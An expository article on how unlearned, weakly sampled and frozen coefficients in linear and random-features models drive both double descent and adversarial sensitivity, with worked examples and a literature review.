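# Unlearned and Random Features as a Source of Adversarial Vulnerability and Double Descent in Linear Models

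## Linear models, small input changes and the double descent curve

A linear model predicts a number by multiplying each feature, a quantity computed from the input, by a coefficient and adding up the products. Training sets the coefficients using examples that come with correct answers, called labels. Linear models are among the oldest tools in statistics, but two of their behaviours drew wide attention only after researchers observed them in neural networks. One is adversarial vulnerability, in which a change to the input too small to matter to a person can change the prediction greatly. The other is double descent, in which the test error (the error on new examples) falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as a modeller adds features.

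Both behaviours depend on the size and accuracy of the coefficients, so they may share a cause. The training data may leave some coefficients undetermined, so that noise or a random starting point sets their values instead.

### Least squares when the data run out

A linear model with p features is trained on n examples. Each row of the matrix X contains the features of one example, y is the list of labels and β is the list of coefficients. The model's predictions on the training examples are Xβ, and least squares finds the β that minimizes ‖Xβ − y‖², the sum of the squared errors.

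With fewer features than examples, and no feature that merely repeats a combination of the others, exactly one β does this:

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. With more features than examples there are more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly. Some rule has to choose among them. Theorists usually study the minimum-norm interpolator, the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length:

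β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The changeover, near p = n, is the interpolation threshold.

If the only training example has features (1, 2) and label 5, the coefficients (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it exactly. Their lengths are 5, about 3.2 and about 2.2. The rule chooses (1, 2) because no exact fit is shorter. The training data do not vary in the direction (2, −1), which is at right angles to the example, so the rule gives that direction zero weight. Moving an input in that direction does not change the prediction.

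This rule matters in practice because gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains neural networks, arrives at the same answer when the coefficients start from zero. Each step adds multiples of the training rows, so the coefficients never pick up a component at right angles to all of them, and only one exact fit lacks such a component. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) point out in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that the solution to ridge regression, which adds a penalty on ‖β‖² to the least-squares objective, also tends to the minimum-norm one as the penalty shrinks to zero.

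The two formulas for β̂ are cases of a single one, β̂ = X⁺y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. The singular value decomposition shows how it works. It finds a set of mutually perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in feature space and gives each a singular value σᵣ, which measures how much the training examples spread out along it. (More exactly, σᵣ² is the sum of the examples' squared components along vᵣ.) Each direction with a non-zero σᵣ also has a unit vector uᵣ, with one entry per example, that records the pattern of those components across the training set. In these terms

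β̂ = Σᵣ (uᵣ·y / σᵣ) vᵣ,

with the sum running over the non-zero singular values only. For each direction, then, least squares takes the part of the labels that follows the pattern uᵣ and divides it by the spread. An unseen direction has no spread and gets a coefficient of zero. A weakly sampled direction has a little, and there the division magnifies whatever error the labels contain: a label error of 0.1 along uᵣ shifts the coefficient by 0.01 when σᵣ is 10, and by 10 when σᵣ is 0.01. *Double Descent Demystified*, a tutorial on the peak in ordinary regression, builds its account on that division.

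### Random features as a stand-in for a network

Nothing so far requires the features to be the raw inputs. In the random-features model, which goes back to Rahimi and Recht, an input x with d coordinates becomes p features of the form

zⱼ = φ(θⱼ·x / √d).

Each θⱼ is a random vector, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function such as the ReLU, max(u, 0). The prediction is a weighted sum of the zⱼ. This is a two-layer neural network with its first layer frozen at random values, so training adjusts only the output weights.

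Theorists like the random features model because fitting it is still least squares, with the features zⱼ in the columns of X, while the prediction is a nonlinear function of the input, as in a real network. The model also lets the number of parameters p vary independently of the input dimension d. When the features are the inputs, as in plain regression, p equals d, so we can't tell whether an effect comes from more parameters or higher-dimensional data. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, cite this as one reason for moving beyond the plain linear model.

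Hastie and colleagues describe networks with so many parameters that training barely moves the weights from their random starting values, a regime known as lazy training. Such a network is approximately linear in the small changes to its weights. Its features are the gradients of its output with respect to each weight, calculated at the starting values, and they are random because those values are random.

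A random-features model is a limited stand-in for a trained neural network. In the setting that Mei and Montanari analyse, where n, p and d all grow in proportion, it can learn only the linear part of the true function, and its test error cannot fall below the size of the nonlinear part. A network that trains its first layer does not have this limit. Results on random features therefore show what overparameterization and random weights can do by themselves, but we can infer little from them about how well a trained network performs.

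### The double descent curve and its history

In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as features are added, because a model with too few features misses real patterns and one with too many fits noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended this curve past the interpolation threshold and named the resulting shape "double descent". In one experiment they trained random-features models on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Test error followed the U, then rose sharply to a peak at 10,000 features, where the fitted model had no predictive ability. With more features, it fell below the bottom of the U. The length of the coefficient vector also peaked at 10,000 features. Fully trained two-layer networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees) gave similar error curves.

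Researchers had observed the effect decades before Belkin and colleagues suggested that statisticians had overlooked it because they tended to use a fixed set of features or to regularize. In a letter of reply, *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) pointed to experiments by Vallet and co-workers in 1989, which found the peak in pseudoinverse classifiers on artificial data by varying the number of examples rather than the number of features. In 1990 Opper and co-workers proved that, in particular settings, error falls as one moves away from n = p. In 2000 Duin published curves on real data that look much like the modern ones. Perhaps the oddest early finding came in 1998, when Skurichina and Duin improved a classifier at the threshold by adding purely random features.

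The letter also reports that the linear support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin, showed no peak in Duin's experiments. So linearity alone does not produce double descent, and the rule used to fit the model also matters.

In 2019, Hastie and colleagues developed an exact theory for plain linear regression. They showed that the error of the minimum-norm solution diverges as p/n approaches 1, then falls as p/n increases further because the variance (the part of the error due to label noise) shrinks. Their intuition is that with more columns, the model can fit the same labels using more and smaller coefficients. But when the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled and the model includes every relevant feature, the error is lowest at p/n below 1, and with a strong signal it eventually rises again as p grows.

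Mei and Montanari derived a formula for the test error of random features models in the large-scale limit. In these models, by contrast, test error is lowest when there are far more features than examples. They found a peak in test error even when the labels contain no noise and the true function is linear, so label noise cannot be the only cause. With the best choice of ridge penalty, the peak disappears and test error only falls as the number of features grows.

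*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found the same rise and fall in deep networks, using image classifiers and Transformers trained for translation. It appeared over the course of training as well as across model sizes. For some Transformers, multiplying the training data by 4.5 made the test loss worse, because the larger dataset moved the threshold to the model's size. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect of added data in the linear case, holding the dimension fixed while n varies. In the deep networks, label noise made every version of the effect stronger, and without it the peak on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, flattened to a plateau. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks on adversarial inputs, the error on such inputs also peaked prominently, even without label noise.

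It is unclear how much double descent matters in current practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity for nonlinear models, that practices such as early stopping remove the peak, and that scaling studies of language models generally do not show one. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) adds that double descent is neither new nor unique to deep learning. These arguments do not affect the mathematics of the linear case. If anything, they make linear models the right place to study double descent, since the peak there is large and every quantity behind it has a formula.

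### From small input changes to an exact error

An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen to cause a large prediction error. Such perturbations became famous in deep image classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear behaviour is enough to make a model vulnerable to them when the input has many dimensions. Early guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

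They consider a linear model with weights w, an image of d pixels, and an attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε. The output changes most when every pixel shifts by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. If the weights have average magnitude m, the total change is εmd, which grows with d even though the limit per pixel stays the same. For a 784-pixel digit and ε = 0.25, that is 196m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and with equal weights they typically add up to about εm√d, or 7m.

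Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression model, a linear classifier, trained to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on digits changed with ε = 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

This argument holds m fixed while d grows, but the product εmd need not grow if the weights shrink fast enough. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) objects that linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples in experiments. A textbook, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), helps to explain why by stating that small perturbations can succeed when |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖. In high dimensions, this condition is typical of a weight vector pointing in a random direction. A trained weight vector may or may not satisfy it, so a linear model's vulnerability depends on the size of its trained weights as well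 as on its dimension.

For regression with squared error the dependence on coefficient size is exact. Let x be a test input, y its label and r = y − x·β the model's ordinary miss. An attacker adds a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, which changes the miss to r − δ·β. The attacker wants δ·β to be as large as possible in magnitude, with its sign opposite to that of r. By definition, the largest value of δ·β over all δ of norm at most 1 is the dual norm of β, written ‖β‖∗, so with a budget of ε the best the attacker can do is ε‖β‖∗. Flipping the sign of δ is always allowed. The two parts of the miss therefore add, and the worst-case squared error is

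(|y − x·β| + ε‖β‖∗)².

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove this for a family of norms. When the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of β, and the worst perturbation points along β. When the budget limits the change to each coordinate, as in the pixel example, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients. With β = (3, 4), r = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, an ordinary squared error of 0.25 becomes (0.5 + 0.1 × 5)² = 1 under the Euclidean budget and (0.5 + 0.1 × 7)² = 1.44 under the per-coordinate budget. The gap can be far wider in many dimensions. A β with d coefficients of 1/√d has Euclidean length 1 but an absolute sum of √d.

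Ribeiro and Schön deduce that the adversarial error, averaged over test examples, always lies between one and two times R + ε²‖β‖∗², where R is the ordinary test error. The test error and the coefficient norm at each p therefore determine the adversarial error to within a factor of two.

### When the true answer moves as well

The formula keeps y fixed while x moves. For an invisible change to a photograph that is plainly right, since a 3 is still a 3. In regression it is often wrong. If the true label is y = x·β∗ (the star on β marks the true coefficients and has nothing to do with dual norms), then a change to the input changes the correct answer too. The miss after the attack is (x + δ)·(β∗ − β̂), and the same reasoning with a Euclidean budget gives a worst case of

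(|x·(β̂ − β∗)| + ε‖β̂ − β∗‖)².

Prediction sensitivity, ‖β̂‖, measures how fast the prediction can change as the input changes. Error sensitivity, ‖β̂ − β∗‖, measures how fast the prediction can move away from the true value. If house prices rise by 3,000 dollars per square metre of floor area, a model that predicts exactly this increase has a prediction sensitivity of 3,000 and an error sensitivity of zero. For a model that ignores floor area, the two values are swapped.

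In a random-features model, the prediction is not linear in x, so its gradient with respect to x replaces β̂. The formulas then hold approximately for small ε.

Work on classifiers makes a similar distinction. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) separates definitions based on whether the prediction changed from those based on whether the new prediction differs from the perturbed input's true label. The definitions agree when the original prediction was correct and the perturbation doesn't change the true label. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) requires the label to stay the same, and counts a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier gives the same answer before and after. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes that perturbed inputs usually come without labels, which makes the second kind of definition hard to apply in practice. Error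 sensitivity has the same drawback because it requires β∗, which practitioners don't have, although a theorist who generated the data does.

The length of the fitted coefficient vector, ‖β̂‖, still gives some information about its error, ‖β̂ − β∗‖. By the triangle inequality, ‖β̂‖ can exceed ‖β∗‖ by at most this error, so a fitted vector much longer than the true one must be badly wrong. A short one may also be wrong, like the model that ignores floor area. This suggests that the peak in coefficient length that Belkin and colleagues plotted beside the peak in test error is more than a coincidence.

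Do the peak in test error and the sensitivity to small input changes come from the same badly determined coefficients? Researchers who have looked for a link describe it differently. *Double Descent Demystified* constructs adversarial inputs by pushing test examples along the weakly sampled directions to which it attributes the peak. *The Geometry of Over-parameterized Regression and Adversarial Perturbations* (Rocks and Mehta, 2021) ties adversarial perturbations to bias, the error that remains when a model cannot express or has not seen part of the pattern.

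## Four ways a feature can be unlearned

"Unlearned" can describe at least four conditions of a linear model, and not all of them make the model sensitive. A direction may be absent from the training data, or so weakly sampled that its fitted coefficient is mostly noise. The model may have no feature for something that affects the label. Training may also leave a random starting value unchanged.

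Two input coordinates are enough to show all four ways. Let the true coefficients be β∗ = (1, 0), so the correct label equals the first coordinate and the second is irrelevant.

### Directions in which the training data do not vary

Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 0) with label 1. Any coefficients of the form (1, b) fit it exactly, and the minimum-norm interpolator is (1, 0), which gives the second coordinate no weight. This is correct if the true coefficients are (1, 0), but only by luck, because true coefficients of (1, 3) would produce the same label and the same fit. In that case, the prediction sensitivity would still be 1, but the error sensitivity would be 3 instead of 0. Raising the second coordinate by 0.1 would raise the true answer by 0.3 without changing the prediction.

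So an unseen direction makes the model respond too little. With correct labels this holds in general. Let P = X⁺X be the projection that keeps the part of a vector lying in the span of the training inputs and drops the rest. If y = Xβ∗, then

β̂ = X⁺Xβ∗ = Pβ∗.

A projection never lengthens a vector, so ‖β̂‖ ≤ ‖β∗‖. A minimum-norm fit to correct labels therefore has no more prediction sensitivity than the true model, however many directions are unseen.

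It can still make the prediction sensitive to an irrelevant input. If the one training input is (1, 1), with correct label 1, the fit is (½, ½), and the prediction responds to the irrelevant second coordinate. But the response is weak, and the error ‖β̂ − β∗‖ cannot exceed ‖β∗‖. *Double Descent Demystified* uses this lost part of β∗ to explain why, past the interpolation threshold, test error was low on two real datasets (California house prices and diabetes) and high on a third (life expectancy).

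A model can also learn a coefficient of zero. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) built images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black or all white, depending on the class. They trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 images of each class, and its weights on the left half came out near zero. Because the left half varied a great deal in the training data, the model learned that it was irrelevant. Following the gradient from a black image turned its right half grey and then white, which changed its true class, so the result was not an adversarial example.

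### Directions in which the data vary a little

Now add a second training example, the input (1, δ) with label 1.1. The correct label is 1, so this one contains an error of 0.1. The two equations β₁ = 1 and β₁ + δβ₂ = 1.1 give

β₂ = 0.1/δ,

which is 1 when δ = 0.1 and 10 when δ = 0.01. In the latter case, shifting the second coordinate by 0.1 moves the prediction by 1 and the truth by nothing.

The singular value decomposition gives the same answer. For small δ, the two singular values are about √2 and δ/√2, and the smaller one belongs to a direction almost parallel to the second axis. The label error has a component of about 0.1/√2 along the matching pattern uᵣ. Dividing this component by δ/√2 gives 0.1/δ.

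A small δ does harm only if the labels also contain errors. With the correct label of 1, the second coefficient is zero for every δ. Repeated measurement also helps. If 100 examples sat at (1, 0.01), each with an independent error of typical size 0.1, their average error would be about 0.01 and the coefficient would be about 1 instead of 10. A direction is therefore weakly sampled when its total spread over the training set is small compared with the noise.

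An ordinary test may not reveal the bad coefficient. If new inputs also have second coordinates between −0.01 and 0.01, a coefficient of 10 adds at most 0.1 to the error, no more than the error in the noisy label. The perturbation causes a larger error because it moves the input ten times as far along the second axis as the data extend. Test error becomes large when some test inputs vary much more along that axis than the training inputs did. *Double Descent Demystified* also checks this mechanism on real datasets.

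Tanay and Griffin prove a version of this for linear classifiers, whose decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the coefficient vector. Increasing the coefficient in one direction tilts the boundary. If the data have no variance in that direction, tilting the boundary changes no classifications but can bring it arbitrarily close to the data. If the data have a little variance in that direction, tilting the boundary changes few classifications. For example, with normally distributed data that have variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle reclassifies 0.2% of the examples.

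Most directions in image data have little variance. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 153 directions hold 95% of the variance of MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 input values, 216 directions hold the same share.

### Coefficients that keep their starting values

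In the earlier example, where the only data point is (1, 0) with label 1, suppose gradient descent starts at (0, 1) instead of at zero. The squared error is (β₁ − 1)², which does not involve β₂, so training moves the first coefficient from 0 to 1 and leaves the second at 1. The result, (1, 1), fits the data perfectly, but its predictions depend on the irrelevant coordinate as strongly as on the relevant one. Starting at (0, 100) would have left the second coefficient at 100, with the same perfect fit.

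The same thing happens with any number of features. The gradient of the squared error is

2Xᵀ(Xβ − y) = 2 Σᵢ (xᵢ·β − yᵢ) xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the i-th training input. Each term is a number times a training input, so every step lies in their span, as it does when training starts from zero. Multiplying by I − P, where I is the identity matrix, removes everything in the span and so removes the step entirely:

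(I − P)βₖ₊₁ = (I − P)βₖ = … = (I − P)β₀.

The part of β outside the span therefore stays at its starting value forever. The part inside converges, for small enough steps, to the minimum-norm interpolator (or, with fewer features than examples, to the least-squares fit), and training ends at

β̂ = X⁺y + (I − P)β₀.

Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the directions outside the span the frozen subspace. They point out that all the individual weights typically change during training, so the frozen part is visible only in suitably rotated coordinates. For example, training on the single input (1, 1) changes both coefficients but not the difference between them.

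*Fit without fear* (2021) notes that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, also stays within the span if it starts there. The argument holds for squared error and for any other loss that depends on β only through the predictions, because the gradient of such a loss is a sum of multiples of the training inputs.

*Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) points out that, as a consequence, gradient descent finds the exact fit closest to where it started. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) observes another consequence, which is that gradient descent can reach any exact fit, depending on where it starts. The training data therefore put no upper limit on sensitivity.

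*Neural Network Approximation* (2020) equates the length of the frozen part with the distance between the trained coefficients and the minimum-norm ones. With p features, n < p examples in general position, and independent starting values of typical size s, this length is about s√(p − n). For 1,000 features, 500 examples and s = 0.1, it is about 2.2, even though each starting value is small. Advani and colleagues calculate the effect on test error for random inputs and nearly noiseless labels. When there are fewer examples than features, the error includes a term equal to (1 − n/p) times the combined variance of the starting and true coefficients. When there are more examples than features, the error does not depend on the starting values.

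With a ridge penalty λ‖β‖², gradient descent also shrinks the component of β along these frozen directions. Each step of size h multiplies that component by 1 − 2hλ, so it halves about every 350 steps when h = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* shows that gradient descent then ends near the minimum-norm solution from any starting point, at a distance proportional to λ when λ is small.

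Without a penalty, the line between a frozen direction and a weakly sampled one depends on how long training lasts. Advani and colleagues solve for the coefficient c along a direction with singular value σ. In units of time that absorb the step size, it is

c(t) = c∗ + (c₀ − c∗)e^(−σ²t) + (ε/σ)(1 − e^(−σ²t)),

where c∗ is the true value, c₀ the starting value and ε the label error's component along uᵣ. As σ goes to zero, c(t) stays at c₀. In the two-point example with δ = 0.01, σ² is about 0.00005 in the weak direction and 2 in the strong one, so the weak coefficient takes a time of order 20,000 to settle and the strong one a time below 1. At t = 100 a weak coefficient that began at zero has reached only about 0.05 of its eventual 10. One that began at 1 is still close to 1.

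Stopping early therefore protects against noise but preserves the starting value. Advani and colleagues found that stopping at the best time gave an error within 3% of that from the best ridge penalty when the starting weights were small, but lost this advantage when they were large.

Random values can also be frozen inside a feature. Suppose a model's only feature is z = x₁ + 0.7x₂, where the weight 0.7 was drawn at random and training adjusts only the coefficient on z. Training on the example (1, 0) with label 1 moves that coefficient from 0 to 1, so the prediction becomes x₁ + 0.7x₂. The label was correct and the coefficient started at zero, but the prediction still depends on the irrelevant coordinate x₂ because training doesn't change the 0.7. Rocks and Mehta describe the effect of such random linear features as an oblique projection of the input. Training the first layer does not necessarily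 remove this effect, since in the networks that Melamed and colleagues study, the components of the first-layer weights orthogonal to the data keep their initial values.

### Features the model does not have

Suppose the truth now depends on both coordinates, β∗ = (1, 1), but the model leaves out the second. Shifting the second coordinate by 0.1 changes the true answer by 0.1 and leaves the prediction unchanged. An unseen direction that the truth depends on has the same effect, although a training example that varied in that direction would help. No amount of data helps with the removed coordinate, because the model has no coefficient to fit for it.

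The missing coordinate also distorts the remaining coefficient. A training input of (1, 0.5) has the correct label 1.5, but the model uses only the first coordinate, so it fits a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 1. The extra 0.5 acts like a label error, and the fit magnifies this error when the remaining feature is small in the training data. For example, an input of (0.01, 0.5) has the correct label 0.51, so the fitted coefficient is 51.

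*Double Descent Demystified* treats random noise, a missing feature and a nonlinear pattern that a linear model cannot express as three sources of the same residual error. Hastie and colleagues calculate the effect of missing features when the observed and missing features are independent and equally scaled. If the missing features account for a variance m in the labels, they add m·(p/n)/(1 − p/n) to the variance of the fit below the interpolation threshold and m/(p/n − 1) above it, the same amount that label noise of variance m would add. This amount depends on how much of the signal the missing features carry, not on how many there are. If m is a fifth of the total signal, the added variance is also a fifth of the signal at p/n = 0.5, but 1.8 times the signal at p/n = 0.9.

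Independence matters here because if the missing coordinate always equalled half the remaining one, a coefficient of 1.5 would predict perfectly, and collecting more such data would not bring the coefficient back to 1.

Advani and colleagues used a random-features model to test whether the part of a target that a model cannot represent acts like label noise. A network with 20 hidden units generated noiseless labels for 50 training examples, and the random-features model could not reproduce that network exactly. They then replaced the labels with ones the model's trainable weights could represent, plus random noise of matching variance. The test error was much the same. A peak in test error without label noise, such as the one Mei and Montanari found, therefore does not rule out noise-like errors in the fit.

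### Where a successful perturbation points

When the model has every feature the truth depends on and fits its training data exactly, the fitted coefficients are

β̂ = Pβ∗ + X⁺e + (I − P)β₀,

where e is the list of label errors. If features are missing, the missing terms go into e as well. The first part is never longer than β∗, so any sensitivity beyond the truth's own has to come from fitted errors or from a non-zero starting point. An unseen direction supplies neither, so being unlearned does not by itself make a model sensitive. With random features, the frozen weights inside the features count as starting values too. This reasoning covers predictions that are linear in the input. With nonlinear features, even a minimum-norm fit to clean labels can change steeply close to a training point.

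When the Euclidean norm of a perturbation is bounded, the prediction changes most along β̂, but it moves furthest from the truth along β̂ − β∗ or the opposite direction. The four conditions therefore imply different perturbation directions.

| Condition | Moves the prediction most | Moves it furthest from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen direction, zero start | Within the span of the training inputs | Into the unseen direction, if the truth depends on it |
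| Weakly sampled direction, noisy labels | Along the directions with the smallest non-zero singular values | Along the same directions |
| Frozen starting value | Partly outside the span of the training inputs, and mostly so if the starting values are large | At right angles to every training input |
| Missing feature | Along the features the model has, above all weakly sampled ones | Along those features and the missing one together |

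In the two-point example with δ = 0.01, the fit (1, 10) points 84 degrees away from the relevant axis. In the frozen example, the error β̂ − β∗ is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the training input.

Someone with access to the training process could tell a frozen value from fitted noise. Retraining to convergence on the same data from a different random start changes only the frozen part of β̂. Retraining from the same start with fresh labels for the same inputs changes only the noisy part. Projecting a perturbation onto the span of the training inputs removes the frozen part's effect, but leaves a perturbation along a weakly sampled direction unchanged.

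## How weakly sampled directions raise both test error and sensitivity

When gradient descent starts from zero, the fitted coefficients are β̂ = Pβ∗ + X⁺e. Here Pβ∗ is the part of the true coefficients that lies in the span of the training inputs, and e is the list of label errors. Multiplying by a test input x and subtracting the correct answer x·β∗ gives the model's error on x:

x·β̂ − x·β∗ = Σᵣ (1/σᵣ)(x·vᵣ)(uᵣ·e) − x·(I − P)β∗.

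The last term comes from unseen directions and disappears once the training inputs span the whole feature space. The sum comes from the label errors and has no upper limit, because the data can make σᵣ arbitrarily close to zero. Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues attribute the double descent peak to this sum in *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold*. *Double Descent Demystified* is a longer, more pedagogical version of the same work.

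### Three factors, one of them open to an attacker

Each term in the sum is a product of three factors. The factor 1/σᵣ is large when the training inputs barely vary along the direction vᵣ. The factor uᵣ·e measures how much the label errors follow the training examples' pattern along that direction. The factor x·vᵣ measures how far the test input extends along it. If σᵣ = 0.1 and uᵣ·e = 0.5, the term contributes an error of 0.1 for a test input that extends 0.02 along vᵣ, and an error of 10 for one that extends 2.

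Two of these factors, uᵣ·e and 1/σᵣ, are fixed once the model is fitted. Their product is the error in the coefficient along vᵣ, which is 5 in this example. The remaining factor, x·vᵣ, depends on the test input, so ordinary test error is large only if ordinary test inputs extend along the badly fitted directions. But an attacker can move any input by ε along vᵣ, which changes the error by ε(uᵣ·e)/σᵣ.

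Adding up the squared coefficient errors over all directions gives the squared error sensitivity:

‖β̂ − β∗‖² = Σᵣ (uᵣ·e)²/σᵣ² + ‖(I − P)β∗‖².

The cross term is zero because X⁺e lies in the span of the training inputs and (I − P)β∗ is orthogonal to that span. A small σᵣ combined with a label error therefore always raises sensitivity, and it raises test error to the extent that test inputs vary along vᵣ.

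### Why the spread is smallest near the threshold

*Double Descent Demystified* explains why test error peaks when it does by adding training examples one at a time. The first example varies in a single direction. The second is unlikely to be at right angles to the first, so part of it lies along the direction already seen and only the rest is new. Each further example tends to add less that is new.

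Suppose there are 100 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. A typical input has length 10. The part of a new input that lies outside the span of the previous k inputs has a typical length of √(100 − k), which is about 7 after 50 inputs and about 1 for the hundredth input. The smallest singular value cannot exceed that length. After the hundredth input, no new directions remain, so more inputs add spread along the existing ones and the smallest singular value grows again.

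The Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory implies that the smallest non-zero singular value for such features is about |√n − √p| when n and p are large. With p = 100, this is 2.9 at n = 50, 0.5 at n = 90 and n = 110, and 4.1 at n = 200. At n = 100 the formula gives zero, but the actual value is typically around 0.1. Fitting at the threshold therefore multiplies some part of the label errors by about 10, while fitting at n = 200 divides every part by at least 4.

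Real data need not follow this law, but the smallest non-zero singular value was also lowest near the threshold on all three real datasets in *Double Descent Demystified*.

However, a model with as many features as examples does not always have a small singular value. Transtrum, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition*, give the example of the discrete Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. It is equivalent to a regression with as many coefficients as samples, so it sits on the interpolation threshold, yet engineers routinely use it on noisy signals. It is stable because its features, sampled at evenly spaced times, are at right angles to one another and equally long, so its singular values are all equal and none is small.

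### Removing one factor at a time

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on California house prices, diabetes progression, World Health Organization life expectancy figures and a synthetic dataset. In plain regression the dataset fixes the number of features, so they varied the number of training examples instead. Test error spiked at the interpolation threshold on all four datasets.

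They then repeated the runs with one factor removed:

- To remove small singular values, they set every singular value below a cutoff to zero, and tried a range of cutoffs.
- To keep test inputs out of the weakly sampled directions, they projected those inputs onto the leading singular directions of the training data.
- To remove label errors, they fitted a linear model to the entire dataset and replaced all the labels, in both training and test data, with that model's predictions.

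Schaeffer and colleagues report that removing the label errors eliminated the spike, while the other two changes sometimes only shrank it.

The formula is an identity, so these experiments could hardly have refuted it, but they do show that all three factors are large enough in ordinary tabular datasets to produce a spike. Replacing the labels did not change the inputs, so the small singular values remained. They did no harm in that run because there were no errors for them to magnify.

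Unlike the other two changes, cutting off small singular values turns a weakly sampled direction into an unseen one, so the model loses any real signal along it. A cutoff helps when the noise in the estimated coefficient would have been larger than the true coefficient.

### Attacks on test inputs and on training labels

*Double Descent Demystified* demonstrates two kinds of attack that follow from the same formula. The first pushes test inputs along the singular directions with the smallest non-zero singular values, which raises the test error drastically. The demonstration moves the inputs far along these directions, so it shows where the model is fragile but not whether an imperceptible change would be enough. Whether a change within a given budget ε is enough depends on whether ε(uᵣ·e)/σᵣ is large compared with the model's existing errors.

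The most damaging direction for a Euclidean budget is β̂ − β∗, but an attacker needs the true coefficients to find it. The trailing singular direction is usually slightly less damaging and depends only on the training inputs.

The other attack changes the training labels. Suppose an attacker adds c·uᵣ to the labels, where uᵣ is the pattern corresponding to the smallest singular value, σᵣ. The fitted coefficient along vᵣ then shifts by c/σᵣ. The training error doesn't change, because a linear model can fit the added pattern perfectly. With 100 examples and σᵣ = 0.05, changing each label by a typical amount of 0.05 gives c = 0.5 and moves the coefficient by 10.

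In the experiments, training sets built this way raised test error by one to three orders of magnitude without affecting training error. The poisoned model is also more sensitive to changes in its test inputs because its coefficient along vᵣ has a large error.

### Missing features and aliasing

The errors in e include the effect of any features that the model lacks. Let the columns of U hold those missing features, and let β_U be their true coefficients. With no other errors, the labels are y = Xβ + Uβ_U, and the minimum-norm fit is

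β̂ = X⁺Xβ + X⁺Uβ_U.

The term Uβ_U takes the place of e. Transtrum and colleagues derive this formula and call the second term generalized aliasing (2025 version titled *Generalized aliasing explains double descent and informs model design*).

Aliasing is a term from signal processing. Sampling a wave of 9 cycles per second ten times per second gives the same samples as a wave of 1 cycle per second. A model that contains only slow waves will fit these samples perfectly by giving the fast wave's coefficient to the slow one. The misplaced coefficient is the same size as the original in this example, but it can be many times larger when X has a small singular value.

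Transtrum and colleagues divide prediction error into three parts. Adding features never increases model insufficiency, the error from patterns that the model cannot express, and never decreases data insufficiency, the error from coefficients that the training data leave undetermined. The third part, aliasing, accounts for the remaining rises and falls. For generic features, it has a single peak at the interpolation threshold.

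More structured features can produce peaks away from the threshold. In a model that predicts the formation energy of alloys, Transtrum and colleagues found several peaks and troughs in test error, all with fewer features than training examples, and the threshold seemed to play no role. They could explain these peaks using the matrices X and U. Neither matrix involves the labels, so a modeller who can write down plausible missing features can predict where the error will peak before collecting any labels.

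Repeating measurements at the same inputs averages out random noise, but not the effect of a pattern missing from the model, because that pattern depends on the inputs and so contributes the same amount every time.

### Error and sensitivity side by side

Test error and sensitivity have simple formulas for isotropic Gaussian data, where the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Let γ = p/n, and let the labels contain independent noise of variance τ². Excess error is the test error minus τ², which is the error no model can avoid.

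Two averages are enough to work out both curves. The label noise contributes τ² times the sum of 1/σᵣ². On average that sum is p/(n − p − 1) when there are more examples than features, and n/(p − n − 1) when there are more features than examples. (When p and n differ by at most one, the average is infinite.) The true coefficients contribute through the span of the training inputs. When p exceeds n, this is a random n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional space, so it captures a fraction n/p of ‖β∗‖² on average. For large n and p, the results are

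- for γ < 1: excess error = τ²γ/(1 − γ) and ‖β̂‖² = ‖β∗‖² + τ²γ/(1 − γ);
- for γ > 1: excess error = ‖β∗‖²(1 − 1/γ) + τ²/(γ − 1) and ‖β̂‖² = ‖β∗‖²/γ + τ²/(γ − 1).

Hastie and colleagues analysed this setting. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same error curve as its benchmark for other kinds of features.

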